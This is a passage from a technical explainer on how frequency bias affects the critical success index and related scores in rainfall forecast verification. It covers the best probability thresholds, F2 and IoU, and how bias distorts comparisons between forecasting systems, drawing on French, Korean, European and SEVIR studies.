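| The certain ones and 50 of the others at random | 100 | 50.5 | 1 | 0.338 |
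| All | 5,050 | 100 | 50.5 | 0.020 |

In this case, CSI is highest when the forecaster warns half as often as the event occurs. The rule puts the threshold at 0.5/1.5, or 33%, and no forecast probabilities fall between 1% and 33%. This might happen where half of the heavy rain comes from large, well-forecast weather systems and half from isolated thunderstorms that could break out on any summer afternoon.

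CSI can also be highest with slight under-forecasting in less contrived cases. When the event in the 1,000 cases became ten times rarer but the hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, the highest CSI was 0.134, at a bias of 0.91.

### How many of the extra forecasts must be hits

In *Quantitative Assessment of Bias Sensitivity of Performance Measures for Dichotomous Forecasts*, Keith Brill of the US National Weather Service writes each score as a function of frequency bias, hit rate and base rate, and derives a "critical performance ratio" between zero and one. Pyle and Brill, in *A Comparison of Two Methods for Bias Correcting Precipitation Skill Scores*, explain this ratio as the share of added forecasts that must become hits for a small increase in bias to improve the score. This general condition depends on how many added forecasts actually become hits, so it holds whether or not the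 probabilities are calibrated.

For CSI the ratio is easy to find. With hit rate H and frequency bias B,

CSI = H / (1 + B − H).

Suppose a few more yes forecasts raise the bias by a small amount and a share s of them are hits. The hit rate then rises by s times that amount, and CSI improves if

s > H / (1 + B).

This is another form of the threshold CSI/(1+CSI). At a bias of 1 it becomes H/2, so a forecaster who warns exactly as often as the event occurs can raise CSI by warning more, provided the share of hits among the extra warnings is more than half the current hit rate.

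If a forecaster issues warnings in order of calibrated probability, highest first, the next cases after reaching a bias of 1 show whether CSI peaks above or below that bias. Warning on them raises CSI only if their probability exceeds half the hit rate. In the original 1,000 cases, 102 warnings gave a bias of 1, with 52.6 expected hits and a hit rate of 0.516. The next cases had a probability of 30%, above the required 25.8%, so CSI peaks at a bias above 1. In the rarer version, the hit rate at a bias of 1 is about 0.23. The next cases had a probability of only 9%, below the required 11.7%, so the peak is at a bias below 1. The peak is also below 1 in the example with 50 certain events, where the next cases had a probability of 1% and the required probability was 25%.

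The best CSI therefore comes with over-forecasting when the probabilities decline gradually, so that the cases just beyond the unbiased number of warnings are still more than half as likely as the average case already included. It comes with under-forecasting when the probabilities drop steeply.

### Why misplaced rain favours larger warning areas

Pyle and Brill note that extra bias often raises CSI when a forecast puts the rain close to where it fell. Baldwin and Kain's overlapping circles show why. When two equal circles have centres one radius apart, the bias is 1, the hit rate is 0.39 and CSI is 0.24.

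Enlarging the forecast circle slightly adds a thin ring around it. A third of the ring lies inside the observed rain area, because 120 of the 360 degrees of the forecast circle's edge do. Brill's condition requires only half of 0.39, or about 20%, so the larger circle has a higher CSI. CSI keeps rising until the forecast area is about 2.3 times the observed area, where it reaches 0.30.

Forecasting rain over a larger area covers more of the places where it might fall, even if the forecaster knows no more about where it will. Baldwin and Kain found that CSI peaked at a bias above 1 for every displacement, and that the bias that maximized CSI increased with displacement. *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures*, an earlier version of their work, found that this bias was above 1 even when rain covered a third of the map.

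When a forecast has the right storm in slightly the wrong place, the geometry is a good reason to expect the highest CSI at a bias above 1. Real rain areas are not circles, however, and if a model misses a storm altogether, a larger forecast area somewhere else does not improve its CSI.

### Discrimination, base rate and the best bias

Signal detection theory lets us vary discrimination and base rate separately. In the version Mason describes, the forecaster's evidence for the event is a single number. It follows one bell curve on days without the event and another, with a higher centre, on days with the event. The forecaster predicts the event when the number exceeds a fixed value. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures discrimination. Mason put this distance at 1.23 for the Canberra rain forecasts.

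The next table shows where CSI peaks in this model if both curves have the same width.

| Base rate | Distance between curves | Best CSI | Best probability threshold | Frequency bias at the best CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.207 | 17% | 1.63 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.441 | 31% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.703 | 41% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.049 | 5% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.191 | 16% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.463 | 32% | 0.86 |

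With weak discrimination, CSI is highest when the forecaster over-forecasts heavily, especially for the rarer event. The best bias falls to about 1 or slightly below when discrimination is strong. Most events then have high forecast probabilities, and the rest are scattered among many days without events. Because CSI is high, the threshold that maximizes it is also high, and warning for the remaining events would add enough false alarms to lower the score.

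Mason's finding thus holds for forecasts of modest skill, such as the Canberra ones, but not for every forecast. A high bias at the threshold that maximises CSI is therefore partly a sign of weak discrimination. As forecasts improve, a service that keeps resetting its threshold to maximise CSI will tend to raise it and warn less often relative to the number of events.

### The same rule for F1 and image segmentation

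Other fields use CSI under different names and have found the same threshold. In information retrieval, the success ratio is called precision and the hit rate is called recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which in terms of the four outcomes is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 2CSI / (1 + CSI).

The best threshold, CSI/(1+CSI), is therefore half the best F1. Lipton and colleagues proved this form of the result in 2014. In the 1,000 cases, the best F1 is 0.537, so the best threshold is 0.268, as before.

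Image segmentation programs mark the pixels that belong to some object, such as a tumour in a medical scan. Researchers often score the result by intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of pixels in both the marked area and the true one divided by the number in either. This is CSI with pixels as the cases. The Dice coefficient, another common score, is the same as F1.

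The rule can therefore distort the size of the marked area just as it distorts the number of warnings. Suppose that in each of many similar scans, 100 pixels certainly belong to the tumour and another 100 around its edge each have a 40% chance of belonging to it, so the tumour covers 140 pixels on average. If the researchers pool the pixels from all the scans, marking only the certain ones gives an IoU of 100/140, or 0.714, while marking all 200 gives 140/200, or 0.700, so the outline that scores better is on average 40 pixels too small.

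If the chance at the edge is 45% instead, the tumour covers 145 pixels on average. Marking only the certain pixels now gives 100/145, or 0.690, and marking all 200 gives 145/200, or 0.725. The better-scoring outline is therefore 55 pixels larger than the tumour's expected size. Raising the edge probability from 40% to 45% has doubled the marked area, although the expected size grew by less than 4%. Someone who needed only the size could add up the probabilities to get 140 or 145 without choosing a threshold.

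## What happens when rainfall forecasts are tuned to one measure

Real ensembles rarely give calibrated probabilities, so forecasters usually have to find the best threshold by testing several on past forecasts. Bouttier and Marchal (2024), in *Probabilistic short-range forecasts of high-precipitation events*, did this for France, using one score for light rain and another for heavy rain. With the best thresholds, light rain was forecast 20% more often than it occurred, and heavy rain about three times as often as it occurred.

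### A French ensemble and two users

The ensemble belongs to Météo-France, the French national weather service. Its 17 members are one standard run of a model with a 1.3 km grid and 16 runs with small changes to the starting conditions and the model equations. Bouttier and Marchal used one forecast a day from July 2022 to September 2023. They compared the forecast six-hour rainfall totals at about 6,800 points with an analysis that merges radar and rain gauge data.

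If a thunderstorm breaks out 15 km from where it was forecast, the forecast counts as a false alarm in one place and a miss in another. To allow for such errors, Bouttier and Marchal replaced the rainfall at each point with the highest value within a chosen radius, in every ensemble member and in the observations. With a radius of 30 km, the event becomes "more than 30 mm somewhere within 30 km", and its forecast probability is roughly the share of members in which it occurs. They also smoothed the members' values a little, which improved CSI by only 0.3%.

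Researchers tuned the threshold for two imaginary users. The first wants to know about more than 4 mm of rain at an exact location and dislikes misses and false alarms equally, so they maximised the equitable threat score, a version of the critical success index that subtracts hits expected by chance. The second issues warnings of more than 30 mm of rain within 30 km and prefers a false alarm to a miss, so they maximised the F2 score.

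For their main results, Bouttier and Marchal chose and scored the thresholds on the same month of data, June 2023. This inflates the scores, though probably not by much, because they tuned only one number for each user.

For light rain, the best threshold was 30%. At that threshold, the forecasts caught about 55% of the events, and about 55% of the yes forecasts were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 35% removed the over-forecasting but lowered the score by about 5%. Any threshold between 25% and 35% scored nearly as well as the best. At badly chosen thresholds, the ensemble scored worse than its own standard run, so a user who gets probabilities without a suitable threshold may be better off with a single forecast.

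The over-forecasting may seem odd for a score that treats misses and false alarms alike, but the reasoning is the same as for CSI. If r is the base rate, one more yes forecast with probability q adds q hits on average and raises the number of hits expected by chance by r. The equitable threat score (ETS) therefore rises if

q > (ETS + r(1 − ETS)) / (1 + ETS).

For a rare event r is close to zero, and the condition takes the same form as the CSI/(1+CSI) rule.

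### The F2 score and its threshold

F2 comes from the same family as F1, but it gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm:

F2 = a / (a + b/5 + 4c/5).

Its best threshold is easier to see if n is the number of yes forecasts, a+b, and E the number of events, a+c. The formula then becomes

F2 = 5a / (n + 4E).

Adding a yes forecast for an event with probability q adds an average of 5q to the numerator of F2 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F2 if 5q is greater than the current F2, so the best threshold is one fifth of the highest achievable F2. Since F2 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 20%, whereas the best threshold for CSI can be as high as 50%.

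### What F2 does to heavy-rain warnings

For forecasts of more than 30 mm of rain within 30 km, F2 was highest at a probability threshold of 18%, where the hit rate was 0.56 and the false alarm ratio was 0.83. Raising the threshold to 38% made the forecasts unbiased but cut the hit rate to 0.3. The other figures in this table were calculated from these rounded values.

| For every 100 heavy-rain events | Threshold 18% (best F2) | Threshold 38% (unbiased) |
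|---|---|---|
| Hits | 56 | 30 |
| Misses | 44 | 70 |
| False alarms | 273 | 70 |
| Frequency bias | 3.3 | 1 |
| F2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| CSI | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Lowering the threshold adds 26 hits and 203 false alarms, or about eight false alarms per extra hit. At a CSI of 0.18, an extra hit offsets fewer than six false alarms, so CSI falls. At an F2 of 0.38, it offsets 12, so F2 rises. The CSI result is somewhat sensitive to rounding, but it holds as long as the hit rate, printed as 0.3, was at least 0.26 before rounding.

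The rates Bouttier and Marchal report for the 18% threshold imply about six false alarms per miss (273/44), and at most 6.6 after allowing for rounding, although they write that there were ten. With a hit rate of 0.56, ten false alarms per miss would mean a frequency bias of about 5, but they state that the event was forecast three times as often as it occurred. Elsewhere they give a ratio of about four, which matches the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm in F2. That weight alone does not determine the ratio, which also depends on how well the forecasts discriminate. For example, the equitable threat score weights the two errors equally, but its best threshold for light rain gave about 1.5 false alarms per miss.

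A storm on 20 June 2023 shows how the two thresholds differ on a map. A line of thunderstorms dropped more than 100 mm of rain near the border between France and Belgium. Bouttier and Marchal mapped the rainfall amount that the ensemble gave a 30% chance of exceeding, using a 5 km radius, and found no areas above 30 mm. When they used an 18% chance and a 30 km radius, the map showed an area above 50 mm that contained the storm. The standard run predicted similar amounts, but more than 70 km away. Bouttier and Marchal add that warning wherever the second map exceeded 50 mm would arguably have caused many false alarms.

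### How stable the thresholds were

A threshold tuned on past forecasts is useful only if it still works on new ones. Bouttier and Marchal found that the best F2 threshold for heavy rain fell by less than 10% as lead time increased from 9 to 36 hours. They saw no clear seasonal cycle in the threshold, though they would need several years of data to rule one out. The largest irregularity came in February and March 2023, which were exceptionally dry.

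With a 30 km radius, the threshold fell from about 30% for the lightest rain to about 15% for 80 mm, with little change above 30 mm. The researchers suggest using the same threshold of about 15% for all heavier rain, including amounts too rare to test. The evidence for the highest amounts is limited. Each of the two three-month study periods had about 30,000 observations above 20 mm but only about 500 above 80 mm, and many of those came from the same storms. At the highest amounts, the forecasts caught fewer than half of the events, and more than 80% of the yes forecasts were false alarms.

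Bouttier and Marchal compared the best probability thresholds for rainfall amounts that occur about once in five years, from 30 mm in one hour to 70 mm in 24 hours. In autumn 2022, the best threshold for 24-hour rain was nearly twice that for one-hour rain, and warnings for rain over one to three hours needed a threshold of 10% or less. From May to July 2023, the best threshold was almost the same for all durations. Bouttier and Marchal think the autumn rain came mostly from large, persistent weather systems, which are easier to predict over a whole day, and the summer rain from short-lived thunderstorms.

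The radius used for the forecasts had a large effect on the best threshold. A larger circle contains more places where a member might have heavy rain, so all the probabilities go up and the best threshold goes up with them. A service that changes the radius has to retune the threshold.

### Why CSI is flat near its peak

A broad range of thresholds works well for light rain because cases near the best threshold have little effect on CSI. Cases right at that threshold have exactly the break-even risk, so CSI is the same with or without them. Cases slightly above it are only slightly better than break-even, so dropping them lowers CSI only slightly.

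The cost can be calculated. Suppose a forecaster drops m warnings with an average real risk of q. If t is the break-even risk, CSI/(1+CSI), and D is the total number of hits, false alarms and misses after the change, CSI falls by

m × (1 + CSI) × (q − t) / D.

A small move away from the best threshold makes both m and q − t small, so their product is even smaller. Halving the move cuts the loss to roughly a quarter.

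In the 1,000 hypothetical cases, issuing 170 warnings gave the best CSI, but a forecaster had to drop 68 of them to be unbiased. Those 68 cases each had a 30% risk, barely above the break-even risk of 26.8%, so cutting warnings by 40% lowered the CSI by only 5%.

In *ForeSay*, Ling, Luo and colleagues (2026) found an even better trade-off. Their system uses recent radar images to generate eight versions of the next 80 minutes of rain. It forecasts heavy rain at a pixel if enough of the eight versions have it there, so the number required acts as a probability threshold. They tried every such threshold on 500 Swedish cases, defining heavy rain as at least 6.3 mm per hour.

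| Votes required | Probability threshold | Frequency bias | CSI, all 80 minutes | CSI, 40 to 80 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 1.92 | 0.176 | 0.145 |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 1.05 | 0.174 | 0.136 |
| 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.110 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.042 | 0.017 |

Requiring a second vote removed almost half of the forecast rain area and nearly all of the bias, but lowered the CSI by only about 1%. Ling and colleagues chose two votes for this reason. The scores imply that about 15% of the pixels with exactly one vote had heavy rain, which is almost exactly the break-even risk. The 15% figure is approximate because they averaged CSI over many cases and lead times.

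A third vote lowered the CSI much more, by another 13%, and left the system under-forecasting. The second vote also lowered the CSI more at longer lead times, by about 6% from 40 minutes onwards.

Ling and colleagues also tried 16 members with two votes, which raised CSI to 0.187 and the bias to 1.53. They attribute the gain over eight members mostly to the larger forecast rain area. However, at least part of the gain must come from the better probabilities that a larger ensemble provides, because one vote of eight is the same nominal threshold as two of 16 but had a lower CSI and a higher bias.

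### When removing the bias is expensive

Removing the bias lowers CSI more when CSI peaks at heavy over-forecasting, because the forecaster then has to drop many warnings. CSI peaks there mainly when discrimination is weak. The signal detection model with two bell curves of equal width gives a rough estimate of the loss.

| Base rate | Distance between curves | Bias at the best CSI | Best CSI | CSI at a bias of 1 | Loss |
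|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.03 | 0.441 | 0.441 | under 1% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.63 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.133 | 0.110 | 17% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.00 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 7% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 20% |

In this model, removing the bias lowers the CSI by almost nothing for a good forecaster, 5% to 7% for one with moderate skill, about a fifth for one with little skill, and nearly half for one with no discrimination.

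Removing the bias also substantially lowers a score that puts a high value on hits. In the French heavy-rain forecasts, raising the threshold from 18% to the unbiased 38% increased CSI but lowered F2 from 0.38 to 0.30, a drop of more than a fifth. F2 treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so users who weigh the two errors that way should expect unbiased warnings to serve them less well.

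### One threshold for each intensity, or one for all

The best threshold is lower for heavier rain, so a system that forecasts many intensities can benefit from a separate threshold for each. In *RainPro-8*, Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues (2025) set one for each rain rate and lead time. Their neural network forecasts rain across Europe up to eight hours ahead. It combines radar and satellite images with a conventional weather forecast and gives the probability of reaching each of a series of rain rates. They chose the thresholds using data kept apart from the training and test sets. The final forecast is the average rain rate of the highest class whose probability exceeds its threshold.

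The paper does not state which score these thresholds maximise, only that the method was inspired by an earlier neural network called MetNet. The results resemble those of a system tuned for CSI. The table compares the full system with a version that uses only radar.

| Rain rate, mm per hour | CSI, full system | Bias, full system | CSI, radar only | Bias, radar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.447 | 1.14 | 0.398 | 1.13 |
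| 1 | 0.344 | 1.14 | 0.292 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 1.14 | 0.245 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.204 | 1.27 | 0.164 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 1.64 | 0.112 | 1.93 |

Both versions over-forecast most at the intensities where their CSI is lowest, and the weaker version over-forecasts heavy rain more. Tuning for CSI should produce this pattern when discrimination is modest. The break-even risk for the full system falls from 31% at 0.2 mm per hour to 13% at 10 mm per hour, so no single threshold could be best for both intensities.

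Averaged over intensities, RainPro-8 had a CSI of 0.279 and a frequency bias of 1.26. PySTEPS, a program that moves the latest radar echoes along their current path, had a CSI of 0.149 and almost no bias (0.98). At 10 mm per hour, the published scores imply that RainPro-8 had both a higher hit rate (about 0.34 against 0.12) and a higher success ratio (0.21 against 0.11), so over-forecasting does not explain the gap in CSI.

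The comparison with Earthformer, another neural network, is less clear. It had a CSI of 0.111 and a frequency bias of only 0.16. It was trained to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts with little heavy rain. When the bias is below 1, CSI cannot exceed it, so Earthformer could not have scored above 0.16 however well it placed its yes forecasts.

*Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes the simpler approach of using one probability threshold throughout. One neural network gives a single forecast for the next hour, and a second generates 30 corrected versions of that forecast. The method raises an alarm at a pixel if at least 30% of the versions exceed the chosen rain rate.

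Park and colleagues chose a 30% probability threshold after testing five thresholds from 20% to 70% on radar data from Korea and France. The threshold with the highest CSI fell as the rain got heavier, and it was higher in France than in Korea at each of the three intensity levels. In Korea, 30% was the best of the five for 20 and 40 mm per hour. Other thresholds did clearly better at lower intensities, but Park and colleagues used 30% for all intensities in both countries.

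The reported results are for one-hour-ahead forecasts of heavy rain, defined as at least 10 mm per hour, in two Korean storms in 2023. In the July monsoon storm, CSI rose from 0.210 for the original single forecast to 0.351 for the alarms, and the hit rate rose from 0.251 to 0.585. The frequency bias calculated from these scores rose from 0.45 to 1.25. For every 100 pixels with heavy rain, hits increased from about 25 to 59 and false alarms from about 20 to 67. The change was similar in the August typhoon, where the calculated bias rose from 0.32 to 1.12.

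The extra alarms in the monsoon storm raised CSI because about 41% of them were hits, far above the original forecast's break-even risk of 17%. But false alarms also more than tripled. This increase is easy to overlook because Park and colleagues emphasise that the new system raised alarms at fewer than 1% of the pixels that the old one had correctly left clear. That percentage is low largely because so many pixels had no heavy rain.

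For the heaviest rain, 40 mm per hour at one hour ahead, increasing the ensemble from 10 to 30 members lowered CSI over the whole of 2023 from 0.088 to 0.080, and from 0.038 to 0.021 on a finer grid. More members should give better probabilities, so the fixed 30% threshold was probably too high. Chance lifts pixels with lower probabilities above 30% more often in a small ensemble than in a large one, and the extra alarms help if the best threshold is below 30%.

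### Training a model to score well

Yu, Lin and Li (2026), in *AlignPre*, train a radar forecasting model directly on hits, misses and false alarms, which changes the forecasts themselves rather than just the threshold applied to them. Their analysis shows why CSI alone is a poor training goal for anyone who wants to limit false alarms.

For a fixed number of events E, CSI equals (E − misses)/(E + false alarms). Suppose an existing model has a CSI of S. Rearranging the formula shows that a new model has a higher CSI exactly when it has a lower total of

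misses + S × false alarms.

At a CSI of 0.2, a false alarm counts only a fifth as much as a miss, and it counts even less for heavy rain, where CSI is lower. A model trained to minimise this weighted total of misses and false alarms can improve its score by forecasting rain over a larger area, as long as doing so catches enough additional events.

Yu and colleagues show that the false alarm ratio leads to a similar total, but with each false alarm weighted by hits divided by false alarms, which is always larger than CSI. For Finley's tornado forecasts, the weight is 28/72, or 0.39, for the false alarm ratio and 0.23 for CSI. Another tornado forecast would therefore be justified only at a risk above 28% under the false alarm ratio, but at any risk above 18.5% under CSI.

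They train with a weight between the two and increase it for heavy rain, where the CSI weight would be very small. Each pixel either counts as heavy rain or does not, so tiny changes in the forecast usually leave the counts unchanged and give the model nothing to learn from. They therefore replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve during training. They report that their method improved both CSI and the success ratio for the strongest echoes in a set of American storms. Two other ways of adjusting the model raised the hit rate but also caused many more false alarms.

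### Why recalibration changes the threshold but not the best score

Recalibration, unlike training, usually cannot change which places a model ranks as most likely to get heavy rain. It replaces each forecast probability with the frequency of heavy rain observed after such forecasts, so a forecast of 18% becomes 8% if heavy rain followed 8% of the time. If recalibration keeps the forecasts in the same order, the same sets of warnings can be produced with new thresholds, so the best achievable CSI, equitable threat score and F2 stay the same.

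Recalibrating the French heavy-rain forecasts would lower the best threshold from 18% to about 8% without changing the warnings the user gets. F2 peaked at about 0.38, so the break-even risk under the F2/5 rule is about 8%. The best threshold on the ensemble's own scale was 18%, so cases to which the ensemble gave an 18% chance must have had a real risk of only about 8%.

The ensemble must also have overstated the risk of the lightest rain, because its best F2 threshold there was about 30%, and with calibrated probabilities that threshold cannot exceed 20%. Bouttier and Marchal note that, in general, tuning the threshold already includes an implicit calibration for the user in question, and remapping the probabilities would not improve the best score. Remapping would still help a user who wants to know the real risk behind a warning.

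Recalibration can raise the best achievable score if it adjusts different groups of cases differently. Suppose a system gives a 20% chance of heavy rain on 100 days in the mountains and 100 days on the coast, but the real risk is 40% in the mountains and 10% on the coast. With a single threshold, the forecaster must warn on all 200 days or none. Warning on all of them gives 50 hits and 150 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.25. If the forecaster recalibrates each region separately, a 25% threshold gives warnings only in the mountains. This produces 40 hits, 60 false alarms and 10 misses, and raises the CSI to 0.36. Using a separate threshold for each region would give the same result without recalibration.

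## How differences in frequency bias distort comparisons between forecasting systems

Researchers usually compare forecasting systems at the same event threshold, such as 30 mm of rain, without first retuning them. If one system forecasts that much rain more often than the other, their CSI values can differ even when both rank the cases equally well.

Suppose systems A and B rank the 1,000 hypothetical cases identically, but A forecasts the event in the top 70 cases and B in the top 170. A's CSI is 0.333 and B's is 0.367, so B looks 10% better, although A could match it by lowering its probability threshold. If B forecast the event in the top 400 cases instead, its CSI would drop to 0.236 and A would look 41% better.

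Systems that forecast a single rain amount have the same problem. A model that puts every storm in the right place but produces only 80% of the rain will forecast 24 mm where 30 mm fell, which counts as a miss for any threshold between those amounts. Multiplying all its amounts by 1.25 would turn those misses into hits without changing where it places the storms.

### Matching the number of forecasts

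*Bias Adjusted Precipitation Threat Scores* (Mesinger, 2008) quotes Thomas Hamill's 1999 warning that comparisons of threat scores "are suspect unless the biases of competing forecasts are similar". Hamill's remedy was to relabel one model's rainfall contours until its bias equalled the other's. For example, if model B forecasts more than 24 mm as often as model A forecasts more than 30 mm, B's 24 mm contour is relabelled as 30 mm.

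Relabelling requires the forecast amounts, so someone who has only the counts of hits, misses and false alarms must estimate how many hits the system would have had at a bias of 1. Shuman did this in 1980 by treating the forecast and observed rain areas as circles. He used their overlap to calculate the distance between their centres, then shrank the larger circle to the size of the smaller.

In *Bias Normalized Precipitation Scores*, Mesinger and Brill replaced the circles with the assumption that each additional yes forecast adds hits in proportion to the events still missed. Baldwin and Kain tested the resulting score on their displaced circles. For biases between about 0.5 and 1.5, it depended much less on bias than CSI did, especially when the centres were about one radius apart. It performed poorly outside that range. Any forecast that catches every event gets a perfect score, even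 if it predicts rain over the whole map.

The assumption can also produce more hits than forecasts. For a system with 100 events, 100 yes forecasts and 80 hits, it implies that the system would get about 15 hits from only 10 forecasts. Mesinger therefore changed the assumption in 2008, making the hits gained per additional *false alarm* proportional to the events still missed. With E events, b false alarms and c misses, the estimated number of hits at a bias of 1 is

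a* = E − W(kE)/k, where k = ln(E/c)/b.

W is the Lambert function, so W(x) is the number w for which w·eʷ = x. The adjusted CSI is then a*/(2E − a*).

Mesinger used this method to rescore a year of forecasts by three American models, using the equitable threat score instead of CSI. In the western United States, the Eta model had the best raw scores for rainfall between 0.5 and 2 inches a day. The other two models, the GFS and the NMM, forecast rain more often. After the adjustment, Eta scored highest for every rainfall amount, which Mesinger took as strong evidence that it placed rain more accurately.

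The 1,000 cases show how far off such an estimate can be. Their ranking is known, so the adjusted score can be compared with the system's actual CSI at a bias of 1.

| Yes forecasts | Frequency bias | CSI | CSI adjusted by Mesinger's formula | Real CSI at a bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.69 | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.347 |
| 170 | 1.67 | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| 400 | 3.92 | 0.236 | 0.268 | 0.347 |

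All three rows describe the same system, yet the adjusted scores vary slightly more than the raw ones. The formula estimates from the counts for 70 forecasts that about half of the next 32 would be hits, but the true figure is 30%. The general reason, according to Munim and colleagues, is that the counts do not record how the system ranked the cases within the yes and no groups. Mesinger presented his assumption only as a convenient way to interpolate, not as a property of forecasting systems.

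The formula also fails when there are no false alarms or no misses. Mesinger suggests treating all events as hits in either case. A forecaster who issued one correct warning and missed 99 events would then get a perfect adjusted score.

### Why the equitable threat score has the same problem

For rare events, the equitable threat score's correction for chance hits does little to remove the advantage of over-forecasting, because there are so few chance hits to subtract. When Baldwin and Kain's observed circle covered 3% of the map, the equitable threat score was practically equal to CSI, and both peaked at a bias above 1.

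The effect changes with the base rate. When the circle covered 28% of the map, the equitable threat score peaked at a bias close to 1; when the circle covered half the map, it peaked at a bias below 1. The break-even condition given earlier for this score explains the second result. At a base rate of 50%, enlarging the forecast area raises the score only if more than half of the added area gets rain, whatever the current score is.

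In the eastern United States, the GFS had a frequency bias of about 1.4 for the lightest rain and a similar bias for the heaviest. According to Mesinger's bias adjustment, this over-forecasting lowered the model's equitable threat score for light rain and raised it for heavy rain.

Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability revisited*, show that the score does not fully correct for chance, since random forecasts have a positive expected score in any finite sample. This flaw is small, because the expected score is below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases. It is also separate from the dependence on bias, since a score could give all random forecasters the same expected value and still reward skilled ones for over-forecasting.

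### How much of a published gain comes from bias

Developers of neural networks for short-range forecasting often compare them on SEVIR, an archive of radar images of American storms. At the highest commonly used threshold, only one pixel in 1,238 counts as an event. To avoid penalising small location errors, developers often divide the map into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and count a block as an event if any pixel in it exceeds the threshold.

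Scoring by blocks puts smooth forecasts like EarthFormer's at a disadvantage, because a block counts as intense if even one of its pixels is. Smooth forecasts spread an intense storm over all the places where it might be, which makes their peaks too low. A block that counts in the observations may therefore have no intense pixels in the forecast. Munim and colleagues found that one such network had a frequency bias of 0.29 for single pixels and 0.17 for blocks.

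They used the order-preserving rescaling described earlier to measure how this affects comparisons. They replaced every forecast value with the observed value of the same rank, separately for each system. If the top 0.1% of forecast pixels start at 150 and the top 0.1% of observed pixels start at 219, then a forecast of 150 becomes 219. They fitted the rescaling on half of the storm events and scored the rescaled forecasts on the other half. Any part of a gain that disappears after rescaling cannot be evidence of better placement.

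The scores below are for the highest threshold and the 16-by-16 blocks.

| System | Frequency bias before rescaling | CSI before | CSI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (repeats the last radar image) | 1.02 | 0.192 | 0.191 |
| PySTEPS | 0.91 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| EarthFormer | 0.28 | 0.208 | 0.251 |
| CasCast, backbone only | 0.17 | 0.147 | 0.264 |
| CasCast, full system | 1.04 | 0.307 | 0.298 |

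CasCast combines a network that produces smooth forecasts, called the backbone, with a generative model that adds sharp detail. Its developers reported that adding the generative model raised CSI by 91.8%, and cited this as evidence that the design helps with regional extremes. In Munim and colleagues' run, the gain was 109.1% before rescaling and 12.9% after. Rescaling removed 88% of the gain, almost entirely by raising the backbone's CSI.

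Two other forms of rescaling removed more than the entire gain. Choosing a separate correction for each event threshold and block size removed 105% of it, leaving the full system 5.5% behind its backbone. Fitting the map to the block values instead of the pixels removed 106%, leaving the system 6.5% behind. Whether the full system scores above or below its backbone therefore depends on the rescaling method, so the scores do not show whether the second stage places intense storms better.

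Because CSI often peaks at a bias other than 1, comparing systems at a bias of 1 could be considered arbitrary. Munim and colleagues therefore also chose each system's correction to maximise its CSI on the held-out half, and the full system was still 2.4% behind. With the equitable threat score, the full system's gain also shrank, from 108.2% to 12.5% under the main method. When they averaged the pixels in each block instead of taking the highest, the full system had no lead at any of the six event thresholds, even before rescaling.

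EarthFormer and CasCast's backbone provide a cleaner test because they have the same network architecture but were trained by different groups. Before rescaling, the backbone's CSI was 29.5% lower than EarthFormer's, a gap that readers would normally attribute to EarthFormer's better design. After rescaling, the backbone's CSI was 5.3% higher than EarthFormer's.

Rescaling can also reveal a larger gain. EarthFormer beat persistence by 8.2% before rescaling and by 31.3% after, because EarthFormer had a large frequency bias to correct and persistence had almost none.

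Munim and colleagues compared six systems in pairs, using six event thresholds and five ways of forming blocks, which gave 450 comparisons. With the map fitted to the block values, the ranking reversed in 64 of these. The further apart two systems were in bias, the more their CSI difference changed, with a correlation of 0.90. The 450 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same six systems. But the pattern also held for DiffCast, another two-stage system, whose average gain over its backbone fell from 82.9% to 5.0%. No comparison between PreDiff and persistence, which both had a bias near 1, changed sign.

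### Global models and the limits of the method

The problem also affects comparisons of global weather forecasts. Munim and colleagues compared public forecasts from FuXi, a neural network, with those from HRES, the conventional high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For more than 50 mm of rain in a day, forecast three days ahead, FuXi had a frequency bias of 0.16, which capped its raw CSI at the same value. Its CSI was 0.025 lower than HRES's before the adjustment and 0.082 higher after it.

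In the European Centre's recent operational forecasts, most biases were already close to 1, and only 9 of 270 comparisons changed sign. For the same rainfall amount and lead time, the CSI lead of the centre's neural network, AIFS, over HRES grew from 0.050 to 0.085.

The raw scores are still valid. When 30 mm of rain falls, a forecast of 24 mm is worse than one of 30 mm, and Munim and colleagues stress that getting the amount right is real skill. People who use FuXi's output unadjusted will miss most of the heavy rain. The raw comparison shows which system works better without adjustment, while the rescaled comparison gives a better idea of which one is worth adjusting.

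This adjustment takes little work if past forecasts are available. When Munim and colleagues fitted the map on storms from January to April 2019, before the test period began, the CasCast gain shrank to 4.6%. A forecaster could therefore have corrected the backbone in advance.

Baldwin and Kain do not claim that a bias of 1 is best for any particular use. They cite a study by Thornes and Stephenson of a city deciding when to treat slippery roads. The city gained more from a forecast provider with a bias of 1.8 than from one with a bias of 1, although the unbiased provider had better accuracy scores.

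Munim and colleagues chose particular comparisons to audit, so their percentages are not estimates for the whole field. They recommend publishing frequency bias beside CSI, as the RainPro-8 paper does, and repeating the comparison after rescaling whenever the biases differ.

### Test data with too much rain

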